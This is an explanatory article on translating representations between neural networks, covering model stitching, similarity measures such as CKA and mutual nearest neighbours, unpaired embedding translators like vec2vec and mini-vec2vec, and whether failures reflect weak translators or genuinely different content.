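# Where translation between neural networks breaks down

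## What translating between two networks means, and how failure is measured

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector, and each entry is the output of one neuron. A layer with 768 neurons maps every photograph or sentence to a point in a 768-dimensional space, and this mapping from inputs to points is the layer's representation. Some models are built only to turn a whole text or image into a single vector, called an embedding, so that a search engine can compare it with others.

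Researchers have found that a fairly simple learned map can often convert one network's representation into another's, even when the networks differ in design and training. But the conversion can fail, slightly or completely, when one network is much smaller than the other, when the two layers are at different depths, when the training data differ, when one network handles images and the other text, or when the concept is rare. Researchers disagree about what such failures mean, partly because of how they fit and score the map.

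### Why the coordinates do not match

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the third and seventh neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged but swaps two entries in every activation vector for that layer. Training runs from different random starts settle on different orderings, so there is no reason for the fifth entry in one network to correspond to the fifth entry in another. Networks may also differ in more than ordering without the difference mattering. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than fifty ways to compare networks, reports an argument that no invertible linear change of coordinates matters, because the next layer's weights could undo it. It also reports the reply that training itself is sensitive to such changes, so rotations are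 the fairer standard for which changes to ignore.

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) took AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and replaced its early layers with those of another classifier. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images, compared with 43% for AlexNet.

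Text embeddings behave in much the same way. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the raw vectors that two embedding models, granite and gtr, assign to the same passages, and found them no better aligned than vectors of unrelated passages. But the raw vectors of two other models, gte and e5, paired up perfectly without translation. Both models build on BERT, an older language model, and probably inherited common coordinates from it, so two models should count as trained separately only if their starting points were separate too.

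### The translator

A translator is a learned map that takes a vector from one network and returns a vector in the coordinates of the other. The usual families differ in how much they are free to change:

- A rotation (strictly an orthogonal map, which also allows reflections) keeps every distance and angle, so if it succeeds, the two clouds of points have the same shape.
- An affine map, T(a) = Wa + c, where W is a matrix and c a constant vector, can also stretch, squash and shift the cloud. It is the commonest choice.
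- A small nonlinear network can bend the space as well.

In image networks and transformers, researchers normally apply the same map at every image position or to every token (a word or piece of a word).

Researchers prefer simple maps because a powerful enough translator could learn to solve the task itself from whatever it receives, and we would then learn nothing about the two networks from its success. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by translating out of an untrained network with random weights. Performance suffered badly, especially when the cut came at a late layer, so their translator was not solving the task by itself.

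Even an affine map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 590,592 adjustable parameters, and it can generally fit up to 769 example pairs exactly, whether or not the networks have anything in common. A score is therefore meaningful only on inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

### Two ways to fit a stitch

After showing that the hybrid fails without a translator, Lenc and Vedaldi inserted one between the two halves and trained only the translator, keeping both halves frozen. This was the origin of stitching. When the early layers came from a similar network trained on the same images, the hybrid's error was 43% for a cut after the first convolutional layer and 50% for a cut after the fifth. When they came from a network trained on photographs of places, the error rose from 43% to 65% between the same two cuts.

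*Model Stitching* (2023) calls the network that supplies the early layers the sender and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver. It also contrasts stitching with measures of distance. In stitching, the experimenter specifies in advance how interchangeable representations should behave, then tests whether they do.

The translator can be fitted in two ways, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls direct matching and task-loss matching. Here a(x) is the sender's activation vector on an input x, b(x) is the receiver's own activation vector at the point where the experimenter cuts that network, h is the receiver's layers after the cut, and y is the correct answer.

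Direct matching: choose T to minimise the average of ‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖².

Task-loss matching: choose T to minimise the average of loss( h(T(a(x))), y ).

For an affine T, direct matching is ordinary linear regression. It has a closed-form solution, needs no labels, and doesn't require running the receiver's later layers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) fits such maps from only 100 images, since each image supplies a vector at many positions. Task-loss matching needs gradient descent through the frozen receiver. Its loss doesn't depend on b(x), so T can produce any activations from which the receiver computes the right answer.

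The two recipes can give different results on the same pair of networks. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Task-loss matching recovered nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and at least 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did well at some layers and very badly at others. Regression penalizes errors of equal size equally, but a large error in one direction may have little effect on the receiver's output, while a small error in another may change its answer. Task-loss matching has the opposite weakness. It can produce the right answers through activations unlike any the receiver produces by itself, so Balogh and Jelasity distrust it as a measure of similarity.

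Direct matching needs both networks' vectors for the same inputs, and task-loss matching needs labelled inputs and the receiver's working layers. Unpaired translation needs none of these. It starts with two sets of embeddings made from different texts, with no record of which vectors correspond, so it can use only the arrangement of vectors within each set. The vec2vec method of Jha and colleagues, discussed later, is an example.

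### The scores

The obvious way to score a stitched network is to compare the hybrid's performance with the receiver's own. Relative accuracy is the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's, so if the receiver classifies 92% of images correctly and the hybrid 69%, the relative accuracy is 0.75. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's loss or error minus the receiver's, and it can be negative because a good sender sometimes improves a weak receiver. Both scores can change if the sender and receiver swap roles.

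Embeddings have no later layers to run, so the test there is retrieval. The experimenter translates a vector and looks for its nearest neighbour in a gallery, a set of candidate vectors in the target space. Nearness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that the gallery holds the target vectors for four captions, and that the translated vectors have these cosines with them:

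| Translated vector | cat | dog | car | bus | Rank of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| dog | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2 |
| car | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1 |
| bus | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |

Three of the four translated vectors are closer to their correct target than to any other, so top-1 accuracy is 0.75. The mean rank is 1.25, and the mean cosine similarity with the correct target is 0.84. Adding a "kitten" vector to the gallery, with a cosine of 0.93 to the translated cat and low cosines to the other translated vectors, lowers top-1 accuracy to 0.50, even though the translator hasn't changed. A retrieval score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gallery and roughly how similar its members are.

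Another measure for direct matching is R², the fraction of variance explained. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the translation's total squared error to the total squared distance of the target vectors from their mean. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0.

The remaining scores need no translator. They measure how similarly two networks arrange the same items, regardless of the coordinates each network uses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares vision models with language models using one such score, mutual k-nearest-neighbour. This score is the average fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other.

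Suppose two toy models place five items along a line. The vision model puts cat at 0, dog at 1, horse at 3, car at 8 and bus at 9. The language model puts cat at 0, dog at 1, horse at 5, car at 7 and bus at 8. If we compare each item's two nearest neighbours (k = 2), those of cat, dog, car and bus are the same in both models. The horse's neighbours are dog and cat in the vision model, but car and bus in the language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours shared, (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8.

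Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of items in one model, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. Five items make ten pairs, and in the toy example an ordinary correlation gives 0.83. (The original version in neuroscience correlates ranks.)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dominant directions of variation. With A and B as the two tables of activations, one row per input and each column shifted to average zero, its linear form is

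CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ ),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the overlap between every direction of variation in A and every direction in B, weighting each overlap by the variance along both. Directions with a lot of variance therefore dominate, and a property that varies little across the inputs barely registers. The toy models get a CKA of 0.92, despite their disagreement about the horse, because the broad split between pets and vehicles carries most of the variance.

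CKA and stitching can also disagree when a representation contains content that no task uses. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a representation with a thousand coordinates of random noise added. The noise lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard it.

### Floors and ceilings

None of these scores can be interpreted only by how close it is to 1. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart. The toy neighbour score of 0.8 has to be compared with a high chance level, since each item has only four possible neighbours and random neighbour lists would agree half the time. With 1,000 items and k = 10, chance agreement is about 0.01.

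Jha and colleagues report a starker case in translating from granite to gte. A baseline that tried to pair up the two sets of vectors reached a mean cosine of 0.85 but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00, while their own method reached 0.87 and 0.95. The cosines are too close to show that the baseline failed and their method nearly succeeded. Presumably gte's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even a wrong vector has a high cosine with the correct one. The chance level is easier to see for mean rank, since randomly ordering their gallery of 8,192 vectors puts the correct one at about 4,096 on average.

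When a score has no obvious chance level, researchers usually estimate one by shuffling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends repeatedly scrambling which item in one network corresponds to which in the other, recomputing the score each time, and using the resulting distribution as the zero point. This matters because wide layers and deep networks both inflate raw scores. Depth inflates them because researchers often report the best match among many pairs of layers, which is partly luck. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for that luck too by repeating the search for the best pair within each shuffle, and it sets any score at or below the chance threshold to zero.

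The highest score two networks can realistically reach is usually below 1. Networks that differ only in random seed (the number that fixes their starting weights) are about as alike as separately trained networks get. Csiszárik and colleagues found that such pairs had an average CKA of 0.92 in one design and 0.88 in another, even after translation. For a vision model and a language model, it makes sense to compare their score with the agreement between two good models of the same modality.

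Between floor and ceiling, translation fails partially, and the measured extent of the failure depends on the ceiling chosen. Lenc and Vedaldi's places network gave 65% error at the fifth layer. The bare hybrid gave 99% and AlexNet alone gave 43%, so the translator closed about three fifths of the gap between them. If the ceiling is instead the 50% error that the network trained on the same images reached at that layer, the translator closed about seven tenths of the gap. The second comparison seems fairer because it excludes the error that stitching at that depth adds anyway.

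### What a breakdown might mean

Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows on the wall, and the shared representation reflects the world that casts them.

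If the conjecture is right, translation between capable networks ought to work, so any failure needs explaining. One explanation is that both networks held the content but the translator was too simple, had too few examples or got stuck in training. Another is that one network represents something the other does not. A more sceptical view is that a trained map is poor evidence either way, because it can succeed between representations that have little in common and fail between representations that share a great deal.

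## The view that the translator is at fault

One way to test whether the translator caused a failure is to keep both networks fixed and change only the translator. If a second translator succeeds where the first one failed, the shared structure was already there. Csiszárik and colleagues provide a small example with stitched image classifiers. At some layers, direct matching failed badly but task-loss matching recovered most of the accuracy. The general argument that translators are at fault rests mostly on larger examples of the same kind, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

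### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks with the same design and the same kind of training data should be the easiest pair to translate between. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested such pairs by training two copies of each of several image classifiers, differing only in their random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The designs included an 18-layer network, versions of it with half and double the width, a 164-layer network and a vision transformer. They then cut each pair at one layer after another and trained a stitching layer at each cut. The stitched networks' error exceeded the original's by at most about 3% at any cut, and the result was similar when the two copies had learned from separate sets of images. They call this property stitching connectivity and conjecture that almost any two networks produced by the same training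 procedure have it.

A large network can fit its training images in an enormous number of ways, so each training run might have produced different internals. Bansal and colleagues call this the "snowflakes" scenario. In their "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. Their results fit the Anna Karenina scenario much better, and not only for networks that differed in their random seeds. When early layers trained on unlabelled photographs replaced those of a network trained on labels, performance dropped by up to 5%.

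Task-loss matching gave these stitches a lot of help, but networks this similar don't seem to need it. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, looked for a rotation between two identically trained classifiers without any matched examples. Their method rotates one cloud of 1,024 points until its dense regions overlap those of the other cloud, repeats this from 50 random starting positions, and keeps the rotation with the greatest overlap. On CIFAR-10, the stitched network classified 72.8% of images correctly, against 73.5% for a rotation fitted with all 1,024 matches known. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 31.2% and 34.5%. An earlier unpaired method reached only 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100. A researcher who had tried only that method might well have concluded that the networks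 had little in common.

### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec the harder task of unpaired translation between text embedding models of different designs, without access to the model that produced the source vectors. They conjecture that networks trained with the same objective and modality, but with different data and architectures, "converge to a universal latent space", so one can learn a translation between their representations without any pairwise correspondence. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is a stronger claim than that of Huh and colleagues, because it implies that a working translator can be learned. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover a vision model paired with a language model.

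Let x be an embedding from model 1 and y an embedding from model 2. vec2vec has five trainable parts, all of them small feed-forward networks. Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, carry x and y into a shared space. A backbone, T, processes vectors from both models there. Two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, carry the result into the space of model 1 or model 2. Together they give two translators (F) and two reconstructions (R):

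F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), from model 1 to model 2

F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))), from model 2 to model 1

R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) and R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y))), back to the starting space

Without matched pairs, nobody can compute the distance between F₁(x) and the correct target, so training has to rely on indirect signs of a good translation. The main one is an adversarial loss, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A separate network, the discriminator D, outputs the probability that a vector is a genuine embedding from model 2 and not a translation. The standard form of the loss is

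L_GAN = average of log D(y) + average of log(1 − D(F₁(x))).

Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and F₁ to lower it, until translations look like genuine embeddings. vec2vec has one discriminator for each model's space and two more for the shared space, where vectors from the two models should become indistinguishable.

A discriminator only checks that the translated cloud looks right as a whole. Suppose that passages about cooking and passages about football form clumps of similar size and shape. A translator that swapped the two topics might satisfy the discriminator while getting every one of those passages wrong. Jha and colleagues therefore add three more losses:

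- Reconstruction: L_rec = average of ‖R₁(x) − x‖² + average of ‖R₂(y) − y‖². A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own space should come back unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: L_CC = average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖². A vector translated into the other space and back should also come back unchanged.
- Distance preservation, which they call vector space preservation: L_VSP = average over i and j of (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))². Two texts that were similar before translation should be equally similar after it.

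(The printed formula for the last loss compares xᵢ·xⱼ with the translations of yᵢ and yⱼ, which here come from unrelated texts. The version above is presumably what they meant.)

Swapping cooking and football could pass the cycle test if the return translator swapped them back. But the swap would usually fail to preserve distances, because cooking is closer to nutrition than football is. The full objective is L_adv + λ_gen(λ_rec L_rec + λ_CC L_CC + λ_VSP L_VSP), where L_adv is the sum of the four discriminators' losses and the λs are weights the experimenter chooses.

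### What vec2vec achieved, and how often it failed

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They used five embedding models of 109 to 278 million parameters, which gave twenty ordered pairs. The two models in each pair embedded a million passages each, with no overlap. Top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates ranged from 0.82 (from e5 to gtr) to 1.00, compared with about 0.0001 for guessing.

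Six of the twenty pairs are weak evidence. They pair up gte, e5 and a third BERT-based model, stella, and in all six the untranslated vectors already match the right partner at least 99% of the time. From gte to e5, vec2vec worsened the mean rank from 1.00 to 5.19. The other fourteen pairs are much stronger evidence, because untranslated vectors scored 0.00 on them. Optimal transport, a family of algorithms that look for the best overall matching between two sets of points, also scored 0.00, although Jha and colleagues gave these algorithms embeddings of the same texts. Those embeddings also contained the structure that vec2vec exploited, but the optimal-transport algorithms failed to find it. The trained translators also worked on tweets and, to some extent, on medical records and disease descriptions. Translation involving the image-and-text model CLIP gave uneven results, while translation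 involving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen embedder mostly worked.

vec2vec itself often missed the structure. Jha and colleagues trained it from 15 random seeds on a pair of related models and from 15 on an unrelated pair, for ten passes through the data each. (Their appendix gives the same two model names for both pairs, evidently by mistake.) For the related pair, 14 of the 15 runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy. For the unrelated pair, only 3 did.

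The method was also sensitive to the removal of its components. In translating from gte to gtr, the full method scored 0.91. Leaving out any one of the distance-preservation loss, the cycle loss, the discriminators in the shared space, or the tuning of the training settings reduced the score to 0.00. Jha and colleagues did not try removing the reconstruction loss or the other discriminators. These zeros are weaker evidence that each component is necessary than they look, because the paper's count of fully trained models allows for only one run per ablation. If four runs in five fail anyway on unrelated models, five ablations would all fail about a third of the time even if none of the missing components mattered, unless the runs started from a seed already known to work.

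Data mattered as well. Jha and colleagues kept a million gtr embeddings and varied the number of gte embeddings:

| gte embeddings | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

These experiments varied only the seed, the losses or the amount of data, and kept the embedding models the same. A result of 0.00 therefore can't show that gte and gtr lack a common structure, since another run found one. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well translation can work. But they picked the best of several initialisations for their main results, so the range of 0.82 to 1.00 shows what vec2vec can reach. A user with one run and no matched texts to check it on might get nothing useful.

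### Replacing adversarial training with linear steps

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, suspected that adversarial training was the weak point and that a linear map would be enough. His method first subtracts the mean from each set of embeddings and scales every vector to length 1. It then has four steps:

1. Sort each set into 20 clusters and match the clusters across the two sets, using only how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. Repeat this 30 times, since any single clustering may go wrong.
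2. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched cluster centres. These descriptions are comparable across the two models, so each source vector can be paired with the average of its 50 nearest target vectors. The result is a set of rough, artificial pairs.
3. Fit the best rotation to these pairs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.
4. Rotate the source vectors, pair them again with their nearest neighbours in the target space, refit, and repeat 50 to 100 times, blending each new map with the old one. One final round does the same with 500 clusters.

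The first step uses the unpaired information, as an example with three clusters shows. In one model, clusters 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.80, clusters 2 and 3 a similarity of 0.30, and clusters 1 and 3 a similarity of 0.10. In the other model, clusters b and c have a similarity of 0.75, a and c of 0.35, and a and b of 0.15. The method tries to pair large similarities with large ones by multiplying corresponding similarities, adding up the products, and looking for the matching with the highest total. Matching 1 with b, 2 with c and 3 with a gives 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.72. Exchanging b and c gives 0.68, so the correct matching scores only slightly higher. With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, too many to try them all. Dar's solver therefore starts from a random matching and improves it by local changes, but it may get stuck before finding the best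 one. Dar runs it 30 times per clustering and keeps the best result.

He tested the method on the same five embedding models, with three runs per pair. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all twenty pairs, and it hardly varied between runs. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, where vec2vec had needed one to seven days on a graphics card. The biggest gains came on the pairs that had given vec2vec most trouble:

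| Pair | Untranslated | vec2vec (best run) | mini-vec2vec (mean of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5 → gtr | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gtr → e5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| gte → gtr | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| stella → gtr | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| gte → stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This strongly supports the view that the translator is at fault, at least among text embedders of similar size. Dar used only about 26,000 embeddings from each model, fewer than the 50,000 from which vec2vec reached 0.81, so much of vec2vec's need for data came from its training method. Because a nearly rigid rotation was enough, the two models' sets of embeddings must already have had almost the same shape. The extra flexibility of vec2vec's nonlinear networks seems to have made the right map harder to find.

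Dar did see some failures, all between gtr and gte. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution for this pair, so he used 30, and such failures became rarer. The bad runs still reached about 90% top-1 accuracy, compared with zero when vec2vec collapsed.

### Better searches for the same map

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, traced much of the remaining trouble to the solver that matches the clusters. Their method, GeoWarP, uses Dar's cluster matching with a better solver. It then alternates between finding the best one-to-one pairing of 10,000 vectors from each side, given a rotation, and finding the best rotation, given the pairing. Each problem is easy on its own, but the combined problem is hard because a wrong pairing and a wrong rotation can reinforce each other, so a good starting point is essential.

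They score translations by the average fraction of candidates that rank above the correct one (FOSCTTM, "fraction of samples closer than the true match"). A perfect translation scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.01 means that about 100 wrong candidates out of 10,000 rank above the correct one. They compared starting points, before refinement, on gtr and gte, the pair Dar had trouble with. Several older methods scored between 0.46 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Cluster matching with 30 clusters scored 0.07 with Dar's solver and 0.000 with the better solver.

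Schnaus and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on ten pairs of text embedders. They averaged over the runs because, they argued, nobody can pick out the best seed without supervision. The average scores were 0.41 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP. The vec2vec average is about what we would expect if most runs end near chance and a few succeed, which fits the seed experiment by Jha and colleagues.

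Translating between vision and language models is a harder test, and the conjecture behind vec2vec doesn't cover it. Schnaus and colleagues paired seven vision models with three language models on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and hid which caption belonged to which photograph. vec2vec generally performed close to chance. On average, mini-vec2vec ranked 22.3% of the wrong captions above the right one. GeoWarP ranked 15.4% above it, or about 1,500 in 10,000, so the better search helped again but still left many errors. The results depended heavily on how similar the two models' geometry was to begin with. Across modality pairs from seven scientific fields, CKA, a measure of that similarity, explained 69% of the variance in GeoWarP's error. Dissimilar models may have less in common to translate, but a weaker resemblance also makes the right rotation harder to find, even if it exists.

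Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, came close to separating these two explanations. They also combined seven vision configurations with three text encoders on COCO, and they ran the pairwise search of GeoWarP on each of the 21 pairs from five seeds. Counting any score above 0.05 as a failure, 68 of the 105 runs failed. Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses the fact that all the vision encoders can embed the same images and all the text encoders the same texts. An experimenter therefore knows which vectors correspond within each modality, without knowing anything about which image goes with which text. The method joins the vision encoders' vectors end to end and compresses the result to 768 dimensions, does the same for text, and runs a single unpaired search between the two pools. The translator for a particular vision encoder and text encoder is then

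W = Q C Rᵀ,

where Q takes the vision encoder's vectors into the image pool, C is the rotation between the pools, and Rᵀ takes the result out into the text encoder's space. None of the 105 runs failed, and the mean error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

Both conditions used the same frozen encoders, and the final translator is a single matrix that needs no other encoder when it runs. A usable linear map therefore existed between each pair, but the pairwise search failed to find it in most runs. On one difficult pair, the pooled method did better without any matched examples (0.0198) than the pairwise search did with 1,000 (0.0227). Compression alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the pairwise search still failed on 13 of 21 pairs after each encoder was reduced to 768 dimensions.

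Yet the reason pooling helps suggests that the translator is not solely at fault. The pooled image and text spaces had a CKA of 0.73, while single pairs of encoders had between 0.48 and 0.68. Averaging over many encoders apparently cancels quirks of individual encoders that interfered with the pairwise search. So the encoders differed in ways that mattered, although not enough to rule out a usable map. The threshold for success is also lenient, since a score of 0.05 means that about 500 wrong captions in 10,000 rank above the right one.

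It is also still hard to tell when a search has failed. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that the rotations with the greatest overlap were also the good ones, so a user could keep restarting until the overlap was high. That worked for simple image classifiers, but for CLIP and word vectors they often needed some known matches. Yin and colleagues warn that the quantity their search maximises can be high even when the images and texts are wrongly matched. They instead check whether searches on other pairs of encoders lead to the same matches, and this check detected failures on COCO.

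### What should happen if the view is right

There is some theoretical reason to expect a rotation to exist. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn from pairs of inputs treated in training as two views of the same thing. Suppose two such networks are trained on different modalities that depict the same world, and the training pairs in both modalities relate the same states of that world. For a particular version of the training objective, the two networks then solve the same mathematical problem in different coordinates, and their solutions are the same up to a rotation. The theorem depends on these assumptions, and captions plainly don't relate all the states of the world that photographs do.

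If translators are the main problem, better ones should remove most breakdowns without any change to the networks. Failures should also be erratic, with one seed succeeding where another fails, as happened with vec2vec. And a translator fitted on plenty of matched pairs should succeed wherever an unpaired search fails, because it is given the pairing. Yin and colleagues' results include a case that fits this last prediction poorly. When they used translated image vectors to recognise models of aircraft and types of traffic sign, accuracy stayed low even with a rotation fitted on matched pairs. A rotation may be too rigid for these distinctions, which would still put the fault with the translator, or one of the two encoders may never have represented them well.

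## The view that the models hold different content

No translator could have helped Yin and colleagues recognise aircraft models if the vision encoder never separated one model from another. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that vision and language models differ in this way because their data differ. In one example, a picture filled with a single colour is captioned "green". The caption doesn't record the shade, so pictures in many shades share it, and a translator that starts from the caption must return the same vector for all of them. More training pairs or a more flexible translator wouldn't change this. Gideoni and colleagues expect the loss to persist however large the models become, because it comes from the data.

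### When a linear map exists

Gideoni and colleagues represent each concept by one vector, for example the average of a vision model's vectors for many pictures of zebras. Let v₁, …, v_N be the vectors of N concepts in one space, V, and w₁, …, w_N the vectors of the same concepts in another, W. They ask when a linear map T can send every vᵢ exactly to wᵢ.

Their first condition concerns similarities. Suppose that every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both spaces:

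vᵢ·vⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ for all i and j.

Then T exists, and it preserves lengths and distances among the concepts. For vectors of length 1, dot products are cosine similarities, so a cat and a dog would have to be exactly as similar in pictures as in words. A linear map that preserves distances also preserves dot products, so a single mismatched pair rules out such a map.

The second condition drops the demand about distances. A linear map from V to W exists exactly when every linear relation among the concepts in V also holds in W:

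if a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N = 0, then a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N = 0, for every choice of the numbers a₁, …, a_N.

Suppose that zebra = horse + stripes in V. Any linear map T preserves sums, so T(zebra) = T(horse) + T(stripes). If the zebra vector in W is not the sum of the other two, T must misplace at least one of the three. Conversely, suppose that every linear relation in V also holds in W. We can then pick concepts whose vectors in V are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and can be combined to give all the rest. Sending each of these to its counterpart in W determines T, and because the relations are shared, T also sends the remaining concepts to their counterparts.

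The first result follows from the second. When the dot products agree, a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N has the same length as a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N, so if one is zero the other is too.

An affine map is only guaranteed to preserve linear relations whose coefficients add up to zero, because its constant term then cancels. Ordinary analogies meet this condition. For example, "king is to queen as man is to woman" means king − queen − man + woman = 0, with coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1. An affine translator therefore preserves exact analogies but may break zebra = horse + stripes, because the coefficients in zebra − horse − stripes = 0 add up to −1.

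### Four points, in both directions

One might expect two spaces with the same analogies to have a linear map between them. Gideoni and colleagues give a counterexample with four concepts:

| Concept | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

A is to B as C is to D in both spaces, because A − B and C − D are both −1 in v and both (−1, 0) in w. But no linear map takes v to w. D is four times A in v, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), and D is (4, 2) in w. An affine map fails too, because it would keep the even spacing that A, B and C have in v. A − 2B + C is 0 in v but (0, 1) in w.

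Translating from w to v is trivial, because dropping the second coordinate gives the right answer for all four concepts. The second coordinate might stand for something that only one model records, such as the lighting in a photograph or the typical syntax of a sentence.

A nonlinear translator can fit the four points from v to w. It could keep v as the first coordinate and set the second to 1 when v is below 2.5 and to 2 otherwise. But for a fifth concept with v = 5 and w = (5, 1), this rule returns (5, 2), and a lookup table has no entry for 5. If the second coordinate is lighting, the first four examples could not have revealed the lighting of the fifth.

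Gideoni and colleagues interpret the example as one representation having information that the other lacks. Strictly, the four points don't show this, because v determines w among them. Adding a concept with v = 2 and w = (2, 2) would make the interpretation correct, since any translator, linear or not, would then have to send 2 to both (2, 1) and (2, 2).

### From exact relations to approximate ones

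Both theorems concern exact maps, but real analogies hold only approximately. In the example, no exact map from v to w is possible. The best affine fit returns (1, 0.9), (2, 1.3), (3, 1.7) and (4, 2.1), with an R² of 0.97. Each translated point is closest to its correct target, so top-1 accuracy is perfect.

The same gap appears with real encoders. Gideoni and colleagues show that if we scale the two tables of dot products (for centred vectors) to the same size, the squared difference between them is 2(1 − CKA). A rotation would be exact only if this difference were 0. Yin and colleagues paired image and text encoders with CKAs of at most 0.68, so the difference was at least 0.64. Yet their linear translators ranked only about 1% of the wrong captions above the right one.

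The condition for a linear map also normally holds when there are fewer concepts than dimensions, because the concepts' vectors in V are then normally linearly independent and have no linear relations to break. A linear map can therefore fit that many examples exactly, even between unrelated networks. Gideoni and colleagues found far fewer of the text models' analogies in vision models and concluded that no linear map can preserve the concepts. But their dataset has 746 concepts, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a standard vision transformer, so the theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion.

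A weaker version of this view still holds. Suppose king − queen − man + woman has length 0.05 in V, close to an exact analogy, but length 0.8 in W. A linear map from V to W that fits all four words must stretch that direction sixteenfold, and it magnifies any noise there by the same factor. The map may place every training concept correctly and still be useless for a new one.

The analogy result also applies in only one direction. Relations that hold in text but not in vision obstruct a map from text to vision, but not the map from vision to text that a captioning system needs. Relations that hold in vision but not in text would matter for that second map, but Gideoni and colleagues, who started from a list of text analogies, didn't look for them. Mismatched similarities, however, rule out an exact rotation in both directions.

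The useful test is whether a translation works on concepts that weren't used to fit it. Linear maps between English and Spanish word vectors pass this test because the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly. But Gideoni and colleagues found that systems joining a vision model to a language model mostly failed to name objects missing from their paired training data.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) got a more favourable result with a different kind of vector. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the classes of 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted rotations between the two sets of vectors on nearly 600 class names and tested them on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated vector to a classifier's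 activations multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20, while a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs had almost no effect. The method worked both ways for all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model.

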